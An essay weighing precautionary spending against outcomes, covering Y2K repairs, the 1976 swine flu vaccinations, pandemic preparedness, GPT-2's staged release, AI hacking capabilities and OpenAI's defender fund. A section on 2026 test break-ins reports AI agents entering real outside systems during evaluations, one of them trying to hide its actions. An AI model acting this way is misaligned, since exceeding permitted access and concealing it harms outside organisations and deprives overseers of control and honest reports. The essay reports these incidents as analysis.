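### The year 2000 repairs

People knew when the year 2000 problem, or Y2K, would arrive, but not how much would break. Many computer programs stored years as two digits, so they might read 1 January 2000 as a day in 1900. In late 1998 and early 1999, analysts expected 2 to 3 per cent of the chips built into equipment such as lifts and power plants to fail. By the last quarter of 1999, tests suggested that 0.001 per cent would, according to the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Y2K Aftermath* (2000).

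American governments and businesses spent about $100 billion on repairs for the Year 2000 computer problem, and estimates of worldwide spending ranged from $320 billion to $500 billion. Hundreds of faults still occurred. Some Medicare payments arrived late and some card companies charged customers twice, but none of the faults caused serious disruption. The Senate committee judged the spending necessary because the evidence it heard in 1998 and early 1999 made inaction look too dangerous.

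Quiggin (2004), in *The Y2K scare*, concludes that most of the money spent preparing for Y2K was wasted. Quiggin, an Australian economist, had argued in newspapers before the date that the danger was exaggerated. He points to countries that did little. Italy's coordinating body first met in February 1999, and the country repaired only critical systems. Eastern Europe almost ignored the problem, and neither it nor Italy had serious failures. In the United States, surveys had found many small businesses unready, and most of them seem to have fixed whatever broke. Quiggin thinks nearly everyone should have done the same, except with a few systems whose failure would have been intolerable.

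Officials, including Basil Logan, who chaired New Zealand's readiness commission, replied that the countries that spent little also depended less on computers (quoted in a newspaper report by Barton). This explains only part of the gap in spending. The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), which worked under United Nations auspices, compared spending in 50 countries after adjusting for how many automated systems each had. Sweden's adjusted figure was still $318, compared with $2 for Bulgaria.

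A better explanation is that late starters paid less for the same protection. In 1996 Y2K repairs cost $1 to $2 per line of code, and people expected the price to pass $4 by 1998. Instead it fell to a few cents as automatic tools improved. Countries that started early had also found out which equipment was at risk. Italy could wait and still spend little partly because the United States had started early. Quiggin asks why Australia didn't copy Italy. Perhaps it should have, but some country had to start early for the others to benefit from waiting.

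The small American businesses are harder for officials to explain because they worked in the same computerised economy as everyone else, but they probably relied on software, banking and power systems that others had already repaired. The comparisons therefore suggest that the last repairs achieved little. Nobody can know what would have happened without the first ones.

Estimates of the waste differ accordingly. Barton reports that IDC, a market research company, estimated that exaggerating the problem cost $70 billion worldwide, or 22 per cent of IDC's estimate of total spending. Quiggin's view that "most" of the spending was wasted implies a share more than twice as large. Nobody seems to have done a full evaluation. Australia's national effort cost an estimated A$12 billion, and the official account of it was 17 pages long.

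Forecasts from the time help to show when spending on Y2K repairs became a mistake. Gartner, a consultancy that had promoted concern about Y2K and sold advice on it, expected 35 per cent of failures to happen during 1999. Critical systems kept working through the first half of that year, so forecasts of failures in 2000 should have fallen sharply. Before the date change, the US Department of Commerce judged that energy, finance, telecommunications and transport were among the best prepared sectors, and that faults in smaller organisations would probably be easy to fix. Starting the repairs was reasonable on the evidence available in 1998, but by late 1999 it was much less reasonable to keep repairing minor systems.

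Quiggin explains that organisations continued anyway because a manager who recommended waiting risked blame and lawsuits if anything failed, while one who overspent could say that the repairs had worked.

### The 1976 swine flu vaccinations

In January 1976, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new strain of influenza, and one died. The strain resembled the one that had killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918 and 1919. On 24 March, President Gerald Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate the entire American population.

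The epidemic never came. *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a 2013 review by Hansen and Tickner for the European Environment Agency, reports that 40 million of about 200 million Americans received the vaccine. Officials suspended the programme in mid-December, by which time they had reports of 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, including six deaths. The disease affected one in 100,000 to 200,000 vaccinated people, compared with fewer than one in a million others. At those rates, 200 to 400 of the 40 million vaccinated people would get the disease, compared with fewer than 40 if they had not been vaccinated. The government faced more than 4,100 lawsuits and paid $83 million in compensation.

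The decision to prepare looks better if we use only what officials knew in March. The 1968 influenza pandemic had cost the United States $3.9 billion, and the 1957 one had cost $7 billion. If vaccination could prevent half of such a loss, spending $135 million was worthwhile if the probability of a repeat of 1968 was at least about 7 per cent, or that of a repeat of 1957 at least about 4 per cent. A repeat of 1918 would have justified the spending at a far lower probability. In *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978), a study for the US government, Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg found that the expert advisers' private estimates, which nobody had asked for at the time, ran from about 2 to 20 per cent.

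Neustadt and Fineberg's main lesson was that officials should have separated the decision to make the vaccine from the decision to inject it. In March, one adviser had suggested storing the vaccine until there was a clearer sign of a pandemic, because he was wary of putting foreign material into 200 million people. Stored vaccine would have caused no nerve disease, and most of the money would still have bought protection.

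David Sencer, who directed the government's Center for Disease Control, thought a stockpile would take too long to distribute. Some evidence supports him, since in 1957 only about a quarter of the doses reached people before the massive outbreaks, and the 1976 campaign took about eleven weeks to vaccinate a fifth of the population. Keeping the choice open was useful only if officials could act on it quickly, as with the pilot in the three-policy example. They could have sped up the response by sending doses to the states in advance and agreeing on what evidence would start the injections.

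When injections began in October, the virus had not reappeared anywhere, even during the southern winter. A British test on six volunteers and an American study of monkeys had suggested that it caused only mild illness. Sencer said officials had reconsidered the programme three times, but they stopped it only after the reports of nerve disease. Hansen and Tickner doubt that mass vaccination was clearly wrong, even in hindsight. Their defence is convincing for making the vaccine in March, but weaker for injecting healthy people in October. The programme did leave behind a national disease surveillance system.

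### A review of 88 alleged false alarms

Swine flu is one of only four genuine false alarms that Hansen and Tickner found. They searched the literature on health and environmental regulation and interviewed experts to collect 88 cases that somebody had called an overreaction. They counted a case as genuine if regulators had acted against a suspected risk and later science showed with at least 67 per cent confidence that the risk did not exist. They looked first at the conclusions of international scientific bodies, then at those of national ones, and reviewed the research themselves where neither existed.

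Their list of cases gives these totals:

| Judgement | Cases | Example |
|---|---:|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The evidence is still unclear | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Regulators never acted | 11 | The measles, mumps and rubella vaccine |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk would increase another | 6 | Nitrites in meat |
| Genuine false alarm | 4 | Swine flu |

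The other three genuine cases were a warning label for the sweetener saccharin, American restrictions on irradiated food, and the planting of extra corn in 1971 to guard against a crop disease that turned out to be mild. Hansen and Tickner argue that in most of them nobody could have known beforehand that the danger wasn't real. They also find that all four led to useful research.

The count is good evidence that critics of regulation often call something a false alarm too soon. It doesn't show that 4 in 88 precautions prove unnecessary, because the sample is a set of complaints, many from the same few authors, rather than a random selection of precautions. If later research found no real risk in any of the 32 undecided cases, the number of false alarms would rise from 4 to 36. Some judgements are also debatable. Hansen and Tickner list the flavouring monosodium glutamate as a real risk,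 though the US Food and Drug Administration considers it generally safe. They accept that other researchers might sort the cases differently, and published their criteria so that others could try.

The review concludes that false alarms are rare compared with ignored warnings. But it didn't count ignored warnings in the same way, and it appeared in a book that consists mostly of ignored warnings its editors had selected.

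This review does not count a decision to study a danger as regulation, so a research grant could never be a false alarm, even if it wasted money. The review supports the view that people overestimate how often precaution goes wrong, but funders can't use it to estimate how many safety programmes will turn out to be unnecessary.

### Pandemic preparedness before 2020

In January 2016 a commission convened by the US National Academy of Medicine estimated that pandemics would cost the world economy an average of $60 billion a year. It recommended spending another $4.5 billion a year on preparation, which would pay for itself if it reduced the expected loss by 7.5 per cent. Governments did not provide that much. The International Monetary Fund later estimated the output lost to COVID-19 at more than $12 trillion, over 2,600 times the extra annual spending the commission had recommended.

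This is the clearest case of a decision that came too late, because the warning, the price and the expected benefit were all on record four years beforehand. No one can know how much the money would have achieved, and it might not have contained the virus. But if it had reduced the loss by only 1 per cent, it would have saved $120 billion, enough to cover nearly 27 years of the proposed spending.

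Some of the preparations that governments paid for were aimed at the wrong threat or not maintained. The United States used tens of millions of protective masks from its national stockpile during the 2009 influenza pandemic and never fully replaced them. Britain's plans assumed an influenza pandemic, and its official COVID-19 inquiry found in 2024 that the country had prepared for the wrong one. In October 2019 the Global Health Security Index ranked the United States and Britain first and second among 195 countries for preparedness, yet both suffered heavy losses from COVID-19, which suggests that a written plan is weak evidence that an organisation can act quickly.

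Other work was ready when people needed it. After an outbreak of the coronavirus disease MERS killed 38 people in 2015, South Korea created a fast route for approving diagnostic tests. It approved its first COVID-19 test on 4 February 2020. In 2017 researchers working on MERS published a way to stabilise the protein that coronaviruses use to enter cells. The Pfizer and Moderna COVID-19 vaccines used this method, and Moderna's first volunteer received a dose about nine weeks after Chinese scientists published the new virus's genome.

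The MERS research remained useful even though the researchers had not predicted COVID-19, because it applied to a whole family of viruses. Britain's influenza plan, by contrast, depended on one forecast being right.

### The staged release of GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually fluent text, but withheld the full version because people might use it for fake news, impersonation or spam. OpenAI released a small version at once, larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November, while outside researchers looked for signs of misuse. By November OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

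The precaution was premature in that this model never caused the harm OpenAI feared. Machine-written spam became a large problem only with later, better models. The staged release also gained less time than it seemed to, since two computer scientists from Brown University announced in August that they had trained a copy for about $50,000.

But the precaution required only a nine-month delay to a model that had few commercial uses. Its worst side effect may have been a loss of credibility. Critics called the announcement a publicity stunt, and people who remembered it had a reason to doubt the next warning.

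It also gave developers practice in releasing a model gradually. Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, who both worked at OpenAI then, later helped found Anthropic, which restricted its most dangerous model in 2026. No one can know whether Anthropic would have done so without the earlier example. Security researchers already customarily told software makers about a flaw before publishing it, and that example may have been enough.

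### Hacking by AI

People forecast AI hacking long before it was a practical danger. In a 2016 competition run by DARPA, an American military research agency, computers found and repaired software flaws without human help. In 2018, 26 researchers predicted in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* that AI would make cyberattacks cheaper and more common, but they couldn't give a date.

Regular testing came next. According to the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the British government has tracked AI hacking since 2023, using harder tests as models improved. In *5 Takes on Mythos*, foxphilip points out that the first edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, in 2025, still discussed the danger in largely hypothetical terms. The second edition, in 2026, described real attacks. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*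 identifies another notable jump in capabilities in February 2026, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave access only to selected organisations, so that they could secure their software first. The programme, Project Glasswing, offered up to $100 million in credits for using Anthropic's models. The UK's AI Security Institute found that the model was more capable than its predecessors.

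Some sceptics thought Anthropic was exaggerating Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen tests into a single index, which mostly measured how well models could exploit known flaws. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead. Some of the sceptics had seen results for an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview, or from tests on which the best models already scored too high to be told apart.

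The practical gain in finding new flaws was less clear. Reports of serious flaws at 21 notable organisations were 142 per cent above their 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above it in May. Epoch AI warns that much of this rise could reflect the money Glasswing spent on searching, since earlier models might have found many of the same flaws. In curl, which is heavily checked software, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Whether the rise came from the model or the budget matters less for judging Glasswing as a preparation, because organisations learned of the flaws sooner either way.

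Because of the seven-month jump, even a defender with a good forecast could have been late. A defender who extended the earlier trend would have expected this level of skill around November 2026, and a defence scheduled for that month would have been seven months late. To allow for the upper end of Epoch AI's range, they would have had to finish more than a year before that month.

### The break-ins during tests

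The first widely known AI break-ins of 2026, including the one at Hugging Face in July, happened during developers' own tests. The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026), a Reuters report, says that the OpenAI agent involved tried to hide its actions. In a September assessment of its own tests, Anthropic described four incidents in which Claude models entered real outside systems.

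In these cases the preparation had a harmful side effect. Developers and governments had sensibly paid for tests of hacking ability, but such tests are dangerous if the model can reach real targets. Developers needed to spend more on isolating their tests as their models became better at hacking.

There is a strong case that spending came too late here. Security engineers have isolated dangerous software for decades, so developers could have started before they had an advanced model. By April they also had clear evidence that their models could hack. OpenAI rebuilt its research environment within weeks of the July break-in, which suggests that it could have done much of the work earlier. It is impossible to know whether earlier work would have prevented the break-in, because capable agents look for gaps engineers missed, and an OpenAI agent reached an outside system again in September.

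### OpenAI's $1 billion for defenders

On 3 September OpenAI committed $1 billion to help organisations with few resources defend themselves against AI hacking. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) lists the intended recipients as water and electricity suppliers, local governments, small banks, non-profits and volunteers who maintain open-source software. OpenAI wants them to use the money within six months because it expects AI attacks to become far more widespread in the coming months. OpenAI had already offered up to $1 million in help after attacks on American water systems. The week after the $1 billion commitment, it offered verified government bodies its main defensive service at half price.

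Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* notes that the $1 billion is credit against OpenAI's own products, so it costs the company less than that in cash. Credits can help a water company find flaws in its software, but someone still has to fix those flaws without cutting off the water. Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (2026) reports that such organisations have long lacked the money, people and time to do this. OpenAI is also providing training and technical support, and it is running a pilot with an organisation that already helps public bodies with security.

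The programme also came late. If defenders use the credits on schedule, they will finish in March 2027, eleven months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The same programme, started in April 2026, would have finished that October. Nobody could have offered it in 2023, because the models weren't good enough. But funders could have paid then for security staff, lists of equipment, and replacements for old systems. Those take longer to provide than software credits, and they also protect against human hackers, so the money would have been useful even if AI progress had stalled. Nobody can know how many attacks it would have prevented.

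OpenAI is warning about a danger and supplying the remedy, as Gartner did before 2000. Its rivals joined the warning, but many of them also sell AI or security products. The British institute and Epoch AI provide a better reason to believe the warning, since both reached similar conclusions about the models' abilities from test results. Y2K forecasters had much less evidence of this kind, and what they later got went against their forecasts.

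### The 2023 letter, before and after the break-ins

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Developers were to use the time to write shared safety rules, which outside experts would audit. More than 30,000 people signed, but no leading developer stopped. Hansen and Tickner count a warning as a false alarm only if regulators acted on it, so the letter could not be one.

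In June 2026, Koh and Sanguanmoo, whose model supports a speed limit that changes with new information, called the letter premature. They argued that more powerful systems had not caused significant harm, and that building them had taught people a great deal about their benefits and dangers.

A month later, AI agents began breaking into real organisations' systems, which weakened the first reason. The known damage, though, is far smaller than many of the signatories feared. The second reason still holds, because researchers in 2023 could not have observed the behaviour of the agents of 2026, which did not yet exist.

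Even a pause that everyone obeyed would probably have delayed the July break-ins by six months at most, to January 2027. The delay would have helped only if developers had used it to build protection they lacked in 2026. No one can know whether audited safety rules would have required better isolation for dangerous tests, or would have dealt with the chatbots of the day and missed the problem.

Developers could also have adopted such rules and paid for isolation without stopping their training. The incidents therefore support the work that the letter proposed more than they support the pause. When OpenAI stopped some of its training in 2026, it had specific weaknesses to fix, which the letter's signatories could not yet identify in 2023.

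Koh and Sanguanmoo's first reason depends on what happened after the letter, so later events can overturn it. A serious AI disaster next year would make the letter look even wiser. Later events don't change what the signatories knew in March 2023, when they had good reason to expect that AI would become dangerous but little evidence that the next six months were the right time to stop.
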